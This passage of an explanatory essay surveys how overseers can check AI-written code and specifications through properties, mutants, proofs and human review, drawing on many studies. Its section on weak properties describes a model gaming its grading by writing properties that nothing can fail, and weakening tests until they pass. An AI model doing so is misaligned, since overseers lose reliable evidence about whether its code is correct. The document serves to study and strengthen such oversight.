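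Keefer (2026), in *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines*, describes asking a model for a fast program to solve the bin packing problem, which is to fit items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. The model wrote an approximate method that can use up to about 22% more bins than necessary, plus one, but Keefer had wanted the exact minimum. A property that allowed the extra bins would have passed, while a comparison with a slow, exact program would have exposed the misunderstanding.

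An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters when properties share a program's errors. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are wrong, and properties from an independent author catch 80% of those. Of every 100 programs, 92 pass, and 2 of those (about 2%) are wrong. If the properties instead share the misunderstanding behind half of the wrong programs, they catch only 40% of the wrong programs. Then 96 programs pass, and 6 of those (about 6%) are wrong.

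### The incentive to write weak properties

If an overseer accepts any program that passes properties written by the program's author, the author can get the most programs accepted by writing properties that no program can fail. A model whose programs are wrong 20% of the time would have a fifth of them rejected if its properties caught every error, but none if they caught nothing. Models do sometimes exploit the tests used to grade them.

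The incentive can also weaken tests without any intent to cheat. An agent that revises its tests until they pass is more likely to drop a demanding property than an empty one. People who build test-writing tools face similar pressure. As Charoosaei and colleagues point out, researchers typically judge these tools by whether the tests pass and how much of the changed code the tests run, and a test that requires faulty behavior can do well on both.

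A separate author has no stake in the program unless the overseer rewards that author when the program passes. Rewarding the author for every failure would instead encourage properties that reject correct code.

### When self-written properties help

A failed test is informative no matter who wrote the property. If a model's program violates a property the same model wrote, at least one of the two is wrong. Such failures are common enough to be useful because writing the program and writing the property require different reasoning. For example, a model can write a quicksort whose partition step drops elements equal to the pivot, yet still correctly write the property that sorting must not lose elements.

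When a model writes its own properties, it also gives the overseer short claims to check. A user who reads "every number in the input appears exactly once in the result" can see, without reading any code, that the model misunderstood the request.

Some properties that a model writes itself draw on knowledge from outside the code. The NumPy function that sometimes returned negative numbers is an example. The Hypothesis developers explain that Claude knew from general mathematics that the function's results should be positive. Claude could therefore write a property that the faulty code violated.

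Keefer, who works for the testing company Antithesis, calls model-written properties "almost pure upside", because the worst outcome is wasting time on a violation that doesn't matter. This is true if the overseer adds the properties to other checks, but if they replace those checks, the worst outcome is that the overseer accepts a wrong program because it satisfies the properties.

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback*, built a system that uses properties to repair code. (The paper is a revision of *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*.) The system has two roles, a Generator that writes the program and a Tester that writes the properties, and one model can play both. It works as follows:

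1. The Generator writes a program from the problem description.
2. The Tester proposes five properties based on the description and turns them into assertions. It discards any that contradict the example tests supplied with the problem.
3. The Tester produces 64 inputs and runs the program on them.
4. If a property fails, the Tester picks the shortest failing input and sends it to the Generator, along with the program's output and the property it broke.
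5. The Generator revises the program, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

With the model DeepSeek-R1-32B in both roles, the system raised the share of solved problems on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, from 64.4% to 76.5%. The best competing repair method reached 73.6%. He and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time:

| Feedback to the Generator | Problems solved |
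|---|---|
| A failing input and its output | 64.4% |
| The shortest failing input | 67.2% |
| Adding properties | 68.5% |
| Discarding properties that contradict the example tests | 71.6% |
| Repeating the cycle | 76.5% |

The self-written properties added only 1.3 points without filtering, and filtering them added another 3.1. The filter used example tests that came with the problems, so it gave the Tester evidence that did not depend on its own interpretation of them.

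He and colleagues also measured how many errors the properties expose before any repair. When they inserted the assertions into the original programs, the share that gave a wrong answer without any warning fell from 25.3% to 12.6%, because about half of those programs now failed an assertion. The share of passing programs did not change, so the properties apparently rejected few correct ones.

In a separate test on 100 of the problems, the same model solved 63 and wrote a property that correctly separated right from wrong solutions for 87. On the hardest problems, the figures were 32% and 76%. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, had found that models write correct code more often than correct specifications. But they asked for complete specifications in the unfamiliar notation of Verus, whereas He and colleagues asked for properties that separate a given set of solutions, which is easier.

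### Does a second model help?

He and colleagues also gave the Tester's role to other models:

| Generator | Tester | LiveCodeBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | None | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-30B | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder | 40.0% |
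| Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 42.7% |

He and colleagues conclude that properties break a "cycle of self-deception", in which a model's tests share the errors of its code. The table gives little evidence that properties from a different model do this better, because a different Tester helped only when it was the stronger model, and most of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Holloway and colleagues, who rotated which models wrote the properties, also found that self-testing did not explain their results.

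One explanation is that different models make many of the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defense program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, working in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed an entry test, and the researchers ran these on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

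Most of the faulty programs had the same geometric error. The task was to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is enough to contain them. The error occurred in all three languages, and only the agents running on OpenAI's Codex produced no failures.

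A property written by a second model would repeat the error if it used the same formula, but a property that avoids the formula would catch it. For example, three points always fit inside a circle whose radius is the longest distance between any two of them, because such a circle centered on one point reaches the other two. Here the longest distance is 10, but a faulty program would report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 10. The overseer may therefore gain more from a different way of checking the answer than from a different model.

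A second model still provides some independence. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems and let groups of five programs vote on each answer. Groups that mixed models got 44% of the improvement that fully independent failures would have given, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. The failures overlapped even more on edge cases such as the largest allowed input, where an overseer most needs an independent check.

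It is unclear whether better models will make more independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared more errors. But Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study failed in more distinctive ways. Their evidence is more relevant here because it is about code, but it covers only twelve models, several of them small.

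A second model should also work without seeing the code. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles? (2024)* had a model judge whether assertions were correct, and it accepted fewer of the correct ones when the accompanying code was buggy. In one case it rejected a correct assertion because the code returned something else. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) had five models write checks for ten real bugs in a Java library from plain-English requirements, without access to the code. The checks agreed more with the requirements than with the program under test. However, Ma had written each requirement from the bug's fix, so it covered the case that went wrong, which an ordinary request often doesn't mention.

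### What people can write and read

A person knows what the request meant, but writing properties is hard. Pierce, who co-wrote *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (2024) with Goldstein and colleagues, says this is because it requires abstract reasoning and because properties don't suit every situation. Many programmers are not used to thinking about what a program should do separately from how it does it. Keefer suggests that example tests come more naturally because they read like stories. In one such test, Alice, Bob and Charlie fill a registry with room for three, and the registry then rejects David. The corresponding property has to describe a registry of any size and any set of users.

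One compromise is for a model to write the properties and a person to approve them. Pierce warns against letting AI tools write specifications "all by themselves", and Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Approval is useful only if people understand what they approve, and the evidence on this is discouraging.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of formal rules would keep a player safe and let it finish its task in a game of capture the flag. The participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules, so they were more accurate on valid rules than on invalid ones. For an overseer, this bias is worse than a tendency to reject, because the overseer's job is to catch invalid rules.

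The rules were in temporal logic, a notation that describes how things change over time and is harder to read than a Python assertion. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023), a survey of engineers at Bosch, 44% rated formal notation as hard to understand and 34% as easy. But ordinary code may not solve the problem. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) studied how well people understand Python postconditions written by models.

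People do much better with examples. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested a tool called TiCoder with 15 programmers, most of them PhD students, in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). In each task, the participant had to find the one correct program among five that were written by GPT-3.5 or taken from a benchmark. TiCoder first showed two proposed tests, such as an input paired with an output, and asked whether each should pass. It then removed the programs whose behavior didn't match the answers.

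Participants chose correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% with it. TiCoder removed one or two wrong programs from the five, which by itself would have raised the chance of a correct blind guess only from 20% to between 25% and 33%. Participants also reported less mental effort and took no longer.

In a second version of TiCoder, participants supplied the output themselves. Their accuracy was 64%, not significantly better than without the tool. One task was to find the smallest number missing from an ordered list, counting from 0. Everyone correctly agreed when TiCoder proposed that `[1, 2, 4, 6]` should give 0, but half of the participants who had to supply the answer said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a wrong test if the tool had proposed 3.

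Since people lean toward approval, offering a choice may work better than asking for a yes or no. For "remove duplicates", the overseer could show the user `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` and ask whether the result should be `[1, 2, 3, 4]` or `[1, 3, 4]`. The answer rules out one of the two properties without the user having to read either. The user should also be able to skip the question, because a wrong answer makes TiCoder discard the correct program.

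TiCoder finds ambiguous cases by generating many programs and preferring tests that split them evenly, so either answer eliminates a lot of programs. In a simulation where a correct reference program answered up to five questions, this raised first-attempt accuracy by an average of about 46 percentage points across four models. Real users would make some mistakes, so they should gain less.

Shared errors limit this method too. If every program the model writes for "remove duplicates" keeps one copy of each number, no test will distinguish between the programs, so TiCoder has no basis for checking whether the user meant something else. An overseer can reduce this risk by asking the model to list different interpretations of the request before it writes any code.

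### Properties from existing documents

Manuals and standards are a rich source of properties. Their writers had no part in writing the new program, so they cannot have copied its mistakes. Turning these documents into properties is also a good way to test the documents themselves. Pierce describes how engineers at the company Quviq turned AUTOSAR, a 3,000-page standard for car software, into a specification that a computer could run. Testing with QuickCheck found more than 200 faults, and more than 100 of them were inconsistencies in the standard.

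Models can now do much of this translation. Lahiri reports that the 3DGen system uses several AI agents to translate the documents that define internet protocols into a formal language. Another tool then turns the result into a provably correct parser, a program that reads incoming data. The system has produced parsers for 20 standard formats.

A model can misread a manual as easily as a request, and a written specification doesn't guarantee that tests will catch the errors. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models a plain-English specification and inputs that triggered the faults, but the resulting tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code. The researchers had kept only the hardest faults, so the share would be higher for ordinary ones. Most new programs also have no document other than the user's request.

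### Fixing the properties before the code

Someone who writes the properties before the program exists can't copy the code's faults or fit the properties to what it does. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests a model wrote after faulty code caught 14% of faults. Charoosaei and colleagues report about 25% for tests written independently of the code. Writing the properties first doesn't prevent a misreading of the request, but it lets a person correct the misreading before the model builds on it.

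Kiro, an AI coding tool from Amazon, follows roughly this order. According to Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests*, the process starts with requirements written in a fixed sentence pattern. One requirement for a car sales app, for example, is that when a user adds a car to their favorites, the system shall display it in their list. During the design phase, Kiro works out which requirements it can test and turns them into properties. The favorites requirement becomes a property that covers every user and every car. Each property links back to its requirement, so a person can compare the two. Once the code exists, Kiro can run the properties on hundreds or thousands of random inputs.

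The property tests in this process are optional by default so that developers can concentrate on the main program first. A team can therefore finish a project without running any, so an overseer who relies on the tests has to make them compulsory. When a test fails, the user can change the program, the test or the requirement. The user needs all three options because any of the three could be wrong, but weakening the test is often the easiest way to get a pass.

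The overseer should therefore keep the original properties and require approval for any change, ideally from someone other than the model that wrote the code. The model can see the properties while it works, since they specify the request more precisely than the prompt. It should not see the random inputs or be able to edit the input generator.

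## How are the properties themselves checked?

Protecting the properties from later edits doesn't help if they were wrong from the start. The table lists four ways a property for a sorting function can be wrong.

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too strong | Each output element is larger than the one before it | Rejects `[1, 2, 2]`, the correct result for `[2, 2, 1]` |
| Too weak | The output is in order | Accepts `[1, 2]` as the result for `[2, 2, 1]` |
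| Vacuous | The output has at least zero elements | Accepts every list |
| Impossible precondition | If the input has fewer than zero elements, the output is in order | Accepts every list |

The last two have the same effect. A statement of the form "if the input is valid, then ..." is automatically true when no input counts as valid.

An overseer will probably notice a property that is too strong, because correct code fails it and someone investigates. A property that is too weak causes no such failures, and passing tests don't show whether the code is right or the property is one that any code would satisfy.

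A contract can be too strong in one part and too weak in another. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a contract for it whose precondition excludes valid characters such as `+`. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so it accepts `Q` as the result for `a`. A single score for the whole contract would not show that the precondition has to be weaker and the postcondition stronger.

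A sound property is not too strong, and a complete one is not too weak. In symbols, if C(x) is the set of correct outputs for a valid input x, then a property P is:

- sound if P(x, y) is true for every valid x and every y in C(x)
- complete if P(x, y) is false for every valid x and every y outside C(x)

Some researchers swap the two words, including Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) in *Verus-SpecGym*, which tests how well AI agents write specifications. Under either convention, nobody can check the definitions directly, because that would require knowing C(x) for every input.

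### Estimating both from examples

Lahiri describes a way to estimate a property's soundness and completeness from a set of inputs with known correct outputs. An overseer can use it before any code exists. To test soundness, the overseer evaluates the property on each input-output pair, and a single failure shows that the property is too strong. To estimate completeness, the overseer alters each correct output and calculates the share of altered outputs that the property rejects.

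One specification that Lahiri examines is for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear in the result twice. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong". Suppose the lists are `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`, so the correct result is `[2, 3]`:

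| Output | Right or wrong | Specification's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `[2, 3]` | Right | Accepts |
| `[2, 3, 4]` | Wrong | Rejects |
| `[2, 2, 3]` | Wrong | Rejects |
| `[2]` | Wrong | Accepts |
| `[]` | Wrong | Accepts |

The specification is sound on this example, but it rejects only two of the four wrong outputs, so its completeness is 50%. A program that always returned an empty list would pass for any two inputs, because the specification requires everything in the result to be in both lists but allows the result to omit elements that the lists share. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes this, and `[2]` then fails because 3 is missing.

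The automated scores revealed three wrong labels and two copy-and-paste inconsistencies across the whole set of specifications. The people who labeled the set had missed all five.

The completeness score is only as reliable as the altered outputs used to calculate it. Lahiri says these should reflect mistakes that people and AI really make. Agarwal and colleagues use the example of finding the first position of a number in an ordered list. In `[10, 20, 20, 20, 30]`, the number 20 first appears at position 1, counting from 0. A weak postcondition might require only that the list contain 20 at the returned position, which wrongly allows positions 2 and 3. If the altered outputs were 0, 4 and 100, the postcondition would reject all three and score 100%. Adding 1 to the right answer would expose the fault, because the postcondition accepts position 2.

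An altered output can also be correct, as when one route is swapped for another that is equally short. Lahiri therefore measures completeness as the share of altered outputs that a property rejects, and does not require it to reject them all.

### Searching for a second acceptable answer

When a task has exactly one correct output for each input, every other output is wrong, and a computer can search for one that the property accepts. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, use this test in LeetProof, a system that turns a request into a specification, a program and a proof. A model first drafts the specification in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, along with about ten test cases. For each test case, the system checks that:

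1. the input satisfies the precondition
2. the expected output satisfies the postcondition
3. no other output satisfies the postcondition

For the third check, the system tries random outputs and then small changes to the expected output. It flips true to false, adds a small amount to a number, or inserts or deletes a list element.

One of its tasks is to decide whether an array could be produced by sorting numbers and then rotating them, as with `[3, 4, 5, 1, 2]`. The draft postcondition was "if the result is true, the array is sorted and rotated". For `[1, 2, 3]`, the expected result is true, because a rotation by zero places counts. The search tried false, and the postcondition accepted it because it constrains the program only when the result is true. A program that always returned false would therefore satisfy it on every array. With "the result is true if and only if the array is sorted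 and rotated", false is allowed only when the array is not sorted and rotated, so the postcondition rejects the wrong answer.

An overseer whose examples all had the answer "false" would have missed the fault. For example, the array `[2, 1, 3]` is not a rotation of a sorted array, so its correct result is false. The search would try true, and even the faulty postcondition would reject that.

The same draft also had a precondition that the array contain more than one element, which the task does not require. The first check passed because `[1, 2, 3]` satisfies that precondition. Only an example with an empty or single-element array would have exposed the fault.

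This method is unsuitable when several outputs are acceptable, and it can lead a model to write properties that are too strong. Feng and colleagues tested LeetProof's specifications on 188 problems. In two of them, the model had added a requirement to make the answer unique, such as a rule for breaking ties. A correct program that broke ties differently would fail.

### Wrong outputs from faulty programs

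Deliberately broken programs, called mutants, produce wrong outputs that look more like real errors. When Xie and colleagues built VeriContest, they asked a model for five subtly broken versions of each correct program, with mistakes such as a missing edge case. They kept a version only if it passed some tests and failed others, since a program that fails everything produces wrong outputs that are too easy to reject. They then used a tool that makes small changes to the code, such as swapping an operator, and created the remaining wrong outputs by changing correct ones directly. The average problem had about 250 correct outputs and 2,250 wrong ones.

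Wrong outputs from programmers' own mistakes are better still. Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input that breaks it. The rival's program has already passed the official tests, so a successful hack yields a wrong output from a serious attempt at the problem. A failed hack can also be useful, because a good precondition should reject any input that the site rejects as invalid.

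In their experiment, agents wrote Verus specifications for 581 Codeforces problems, with a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The table compares two standards:

| Model | Accepts all valid inputs and correct outputs | Also rejects all invalid inputs and wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that looked fine on good examples also accepted at least one bad one, so an overseer who tried only good examples would have approved those faulty specifications too.

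Properties can also be checked against bugs from a project's history. Lahiri reports that model-written postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection from large Java projects.

Another approach is to give each mutant to a verifier, along with the contract, and count how many fail. Misu and colleagues tried this on the function that swaps a letter's case, using 33 mutants. The model's faulty contract scored 36% and an exact one scored 94%. The exact contract could not reach 100% because two of the mutants behave just like the original. An empty contract still scored 9%, because the verifier failed on some mutants for reasons unrelated to the contract.

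In a larger sample of 55 contracts, only 27% of the failures came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant's behavior. The others were timeouts or unrelated errors. Even so, the mutant score matched human ratings of completeness better than a score from altered outputs did (correlations of 0.72 and 0.45). The mutant score seems to work well for ranking contracts but poorly for finding out what is wrong with one.

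### Running a specification or proving it

A Python property runs on any input and output, so these checks are easy. A specification for a verifier can be harder to evaluate, because it may refer to every integer or every possible list, and no program can go through all of them.

Xie and colleagues' tool, Post2Exe, translates Verus postconditions into ordinary Rust programs and runs them on correct and wrong outputs. It could translate 854 of VeriContest's 1,006 postconditions, and 60 of those accepted a wrong output even though experts had already reviewed the specifications. One fault was in the search task for which Opus 4.7 later wrote its weak specification. A correct program returns −1 twice if the number is not in the list, but the reference postcondition also accepted `[-9, -8]`. The fix requires each returned position to be −1 or at least 0.

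The tool failed to translate 18% of the postconditions for hard problems from the website LeetCode, compared with 5% for easy ones. The postconditions for hard problems are also the ones a person is least able to check by reading.

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used proofs instead. Their method, COINS, puts a concrete input and output into the specification and asks a model to prove the resulting statement in Rocq, a proof checker. A successful proof shows that the statement is true, because Rocq accepts only valid proofs. A failed attempt may mean that the specification is wrong or only that the model didn't find a proof.

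The ambiguity was severe. Yang and colleagues wrote and cross-checked specifications for all 164 HumanEval exercises, but the best prover, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, proved every correct case for only 30.49% of them. The best score for model-written specifications, 28.05%, is close to that, so we can infer little from it about how many of the models' specifications were right. Part of the difficulty is the number of proofs, since an exercise has 756 correct cases on average. If each proof independently had a 99.9% chance of success, all 756 would succeed only 47% of the time.

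No specification that passed the tests on correct cases failed those on wrong ones. This is weak evidence that the specifications were complete, because each exercise had only ten wrong outputs and the model tried to prove that a specification accepted a wrong output only after judging that it did. If the model wrongly judged that a specification rejected an output, the tests would have missed the fault.

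Two of the other systems handle failed proofs better. Spec-Harness tries to prove both that the contract accepts a case and that it rejects it, and leaves the case out of the score if neither proof succeeds. Verus-SpecGym tries both proofs too, then translates the specification into a program and runs it. Feng and colleagues tried proofs for LeetProof's checks, but even simple ones took a lot of resources, so they chose random testing. An overseer should probably also use random testing wherever the property can be executed.

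### Models and people as judges

An overseer can also ask a model whether a specification matches the request. This takes one prompt and needs no examples, but it misses many wrong specifications. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, including 191 that tests had shown to be wrong. It approved 49 of those, or 26%. In some of these cases, the model may have made the same mistake when judging the specification as when writing it.

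LeetProof checks specifications with a model judge and then random testing. Seven faulty specifications got past the judge, and the random tests caught two of them. The other five were all too strong. Two unnecessarily required a unique answer, and three imposed limits that the problem did not, such as applying a bound on the input to the output. Suppose a function adds up numbers that are each at most 100, and the postcondition requires the total to be at most 100 too. An example with the input `[20, 30]` passes, and searching for wrong outputs will never reveal the problem. Revealing it takes a correct example with a total above 100, such as one with the input `[60, 70]`.

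Even experts with a clear brief miss faults. At least two experts reviewed each VeriContest problem, taking about seven minutes on average. Two reviewers at first disagreed on 21 of the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe could not translate. Ten of those 21 were incomplete, so one reviewer had missed the fault in each case. The full manual review found only 13 incomplete postconditions among the 152. The reviewers also disagreed about 13 preconditions, and all 13 needed correction. Two independent reviews are therefore much more useful than one, mainly because disagreements show which conditions to recheck.

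One of the disputed cases was a problem about making two kinds of burger from a given number of tomato and cheese slices with nothing left over. The program should return the number of each kind, or an empty list if no solution exists. The specification required that if the result contains two numbers, a solution exists, so it allowed an empty list even when a solution existed. The fix was to use "if and only if", as it was for the shared elements and the rotated array. Wherever a specification contains "if A, then B", a reviewer can check which wrong outputs it would accept because they make A false.

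### How often specifications turn out to be wrong

Feng and colleagues ran their checks on two published benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER, which include reference specifications in Lean. They found problems in 16 of 189 VERINA specifications and 18 of 161 CLEVER entries, or about 10% overall. One of the CLEVER problems was in the reference program. In 28 of the 34 cases, the postcondition was too weak. The VERINA team has acknowledged and addressed 15 of its 16, and the CLEVER team has acknowledged all 18.

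Other researchers use these reference answers to grade models, so the creators of the answers had good reason to be careful. Random testing found 13 of the VERINA faults in nine minutes on a laptop. An AI prover found the other three in about eight hours by comparing the reference specifications with LeetProof's.

Misu and colleagues looked at specifications that nobody had curated. They collected 14,934 contracts for Java methods, all of which a verifier had accepted as consistent with the code. Their system gives each contract four scores:

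- the share of correct outputs that the postcondition accepts
- the share of altered outputs that the postcondition rejects
- the share of valid inputs that the precondition accepts
- the share of inputs that make the method fail that the precondition rejects

A contract counted as adequate if it reached 75% on both postcondition scores. Only 35.6% of contracts did. Another 25.7% scored zero on every measure, because the contract had no postcondition or the model had changed the code.

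These figures are rough. Six models wrote most of the contracts, and several of those models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Two experienced Java programmers rated 100 of the contracts and agreed with the system's verdict on 67. Most of the disagreements were over preconditions that excluded valid inputs, a fault that the definition of "adequate" doesn't cover.

The worst results came from Houdini, an older tool that doesn't use a language model. It generates candidate conditions from templates and deletes those that the verifier can refute. On one benchmark the verifier accepted its contracts for 94% of the methods, the highest share of any approach tested, but only 2% were adequate. The verifier takes preconditions as given and never refutes them, so contradictory ones accumulated. Among Houdini's accepted contracts with a postcondition, 90.7% had a precondition that rejected every valid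 input in the tests. Evaluating the precondition on a single valid input would have exposed these contracts.

The scores can also guide a model while it writes a contract. Misu and colleagues gave three agents a verifier and ten tool calls per task, and let them request the four scores in half of the runs. The agents saw scores from one set of examples, and the researchers graded the final contracts on another. A contract also had to pass the verifier to count as adequate in this experiment.

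| Agent and benchmark | Adequate, without scores | Adequate, with scores | Verified, without scores | Verified, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 52% | 62% | 86% | 74% |
| Codex, SpecGenBench | 60% | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| VeriAct, SpecGenBench | 57% | 63% | 90% | 88% |
| Claude Code, FormalBench-120 | 23% | 28% | 68% | 45% |
| Codex, FormalBench-120 | 25% | 41% | 74% | 69% |
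| VeriAct, FormalBench-120 | 25% | 28% | 87% | 68% |

Every agent wrote more adequate contracts with the scores, though the gain was statistically significant only for Codex on both benchmarks and for Claude Code on SpecGenBench. Most agents also had fewer contracts verified, because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove within ten tool calls. Claude Code submitted 37 contracts that met the score target but did not pass the verifier. This loss would matter less to an overseer who runs postconditions as tests and doesn't need the proofs.

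The separate set of examples is important because a postcondition, like a program, can score perfectly by listing the known answers. Daikon, another older tool, infers conditions from runs of the program and produces something similar. A typical result for the absolute value function was that if the input is one of three observed values, the output is one of three observed results.

### Where the checking ends

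All of these methods depend on something a person has to trust. Altered outputs and mutants are useful only if the original output or program was correct. Spec-Harness treats the existing program's outputs as correct, so a contract that describes a bug in that program can receive a perfect score.

In LeetProof, the same model writes the specification and the test cases, so both can contain the same misreading of the request. If the model misunderstands "remove duplicates", its specification can pass all three checks and still not describe what the user wanted.

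The overseer could check the test cases against other test cases, but then someone has to check those. Lahiri argues that the checking ends with the user, because what counts as correct depends on what the user wants, and the request may leave that open. For example, the shared elements of the lists `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` could be `[2]` or `[2, 2]`. The specification that GPT-4 wrote forbids repeats, so a completeness test would give it credit for rejecting `[2, 2]`. In Lahiri's example of a TiCoder session, the tool shows the user a test that expects `[2, 2]`, and the user rejects it. If the user had accepted the test, the same specification would have been wrong.

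The checks are still worth running because they replace a hard judgment with several easy ones. A person who approves a specification by reading it has to consider every possible input and every output a program might return, while TiCoder's users had to consider only one input and one output for each example they approved.

A computer can also use each answer to run many tests of the property. If the task has only one correct output per input, confirming that output makes every other output wrong. For example, if `[1, 2, 3]` should give true, then false is wrong. If the function returns a list, the computer can try thousands of wrong lists against the property without asking the person anything more. When the property accepts one, the overseer can turn the failure into a concrete question that a user can answer without knowing any Dafny, such as "For `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`, is an empty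 list acceptable?"

The same check can reveal mistakes in the examples, because the examples and the property have to agree. In one LeetProof run, the model's test cases violated its own precondition. The model judge had approved them, but the random tests exposed the conflict. A misunderstanding passes this check if it affects the property and all the examples alike, as in the "remove duplicates" case, but a user who looks at the right example can spot it.

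Somebody still has to choose which examples to show. The precondition that excluded short arrays passed because the example had three elements, and LeetProof's specifications with unwanted limits passed because no test case exceeded those limits. Boundary cases are a sensible place to start, since a property that is too strong often fails there first. TiCoder chooses its examples by comparing many candidate programs, but Lahiri says that generating enough candidates becomes expensive for larger pieces of code, and he lists choosing what to ask the user as an open problem.

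## Where do these checks sit between running code and proving it correct?

An overseer who has a property worth trusting can check a program against it in several ways. Lahiri places them on a spectrum from tests through contracts to machine-checked proofs. The table divides this spectrum more finely, roughly in order of how many inputs each check covers.

| Check | What a pass guarantees | Main cost | What the overseer must trust |
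|---|---|---|---|
| The code runs | It did not crash on those inputs | Almost nothing | That the test machine resembles the real one |
| Examples pass | The outputs were right on those inputs | Working out each expected output | The expected outputs |
| Assertions hold during those runs | The stated conditions were also true partway through | Writing conditions that fit the algorithm | The conditions |
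| Contracts hold on every real call | Every output so far met its contract | Extra work on each call, and a fallback | The contract and the code that checks it |
| Properties hold on generated inputs | Failures are probably rare among the inputs the generator draws | Writing the property and the generator | The property and the generator |
| Bounded exhaustive checking finds no failure | No input up to a size limit breaks the property | Computing time, which usually explodes as the limit rises | The property and the limit |
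| A verifier accepts a proof | No valid input breaks the specification | Writing the specification and the proof | The specification, the verifier and its model of the language and hardware |

Bounded exhaustive checking tries every input up to a chosen size. A computer can run the quicksort almost instantly on all 3,906 lists of up to five elements drawn from the numbers 0 to 4. The faulty version fails the permutation property on `[0, 0]`. If a program passed on all 3,906 lists and did nothing with the elements except compare them, it would be right on every list of up to five integers. Only the relative order of the elements can affect such a program, and five values are enough to produce every possible order.

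The weakness is the size limit. Ten values can form about 11 billion lists of up to ten elements, but none of those lists is long enough to expose a program that fails at 4,097 elements.

The table's order is only approximate, even as a ranking by number of inputs covered. A contract that runs on every real call checks nothing before the code is in use, so the overseer learns of a failure only when a user triggers it. But it checks every input that users supply, while a random test may miss some of them.

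### Coverage and strength

A check catches a wrong output f(x) only if it covers the input x and the property P(x, f(x)) is false for that output. A proof covers every valid input, but it still misses a wrong output that satisfies the property. The table is therefore not a ranking of evidence with proof as the best.

The faulty quicksort's output is always in order, so a verifier would rightly accept a proof of that property even though the program loses data.

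| Check | Lists covered | Result for the faulty quicksort |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the output is in order | All | Passes |
| Exhaustive check that the output is in order | 3,906 | Passes |
| Random test that the output is an ordered permutation | 100 | Fails if any list contains a repeat |
| Example test that `[2, 2, 1]` gives `[1, 2, 2]` | 1 | Fails |

The single example is a better check than the proof here because it specifies the exact output, which is the strongest statement anyone can make about one input. An overseer who hears that a program is "verified" should therefore ask what theorem was proved before asking about the proof.

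### How little "verified" can mean

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) looked at what AI-written proofs establish. They rebuilt an earlier pipeline in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7, making ten attempts at each problem in three collections of programming exercises.

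| Benchmark | Accepted by the verifier | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | All attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 92.6% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% | 55.2% |

When a program has no postcondition, Dafny still checks that it is well formed and always finishes, but the program can return any answer and pass. The pipeline's prompt included a sample program with no postcondition, and the model apparently copied its form. The sample contained test cases, but Dafny assumes they are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

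Ordinary example tests were much stricter. On LiveCodeBench, at least 38% of the accepted programs that the researchers could run failed them.

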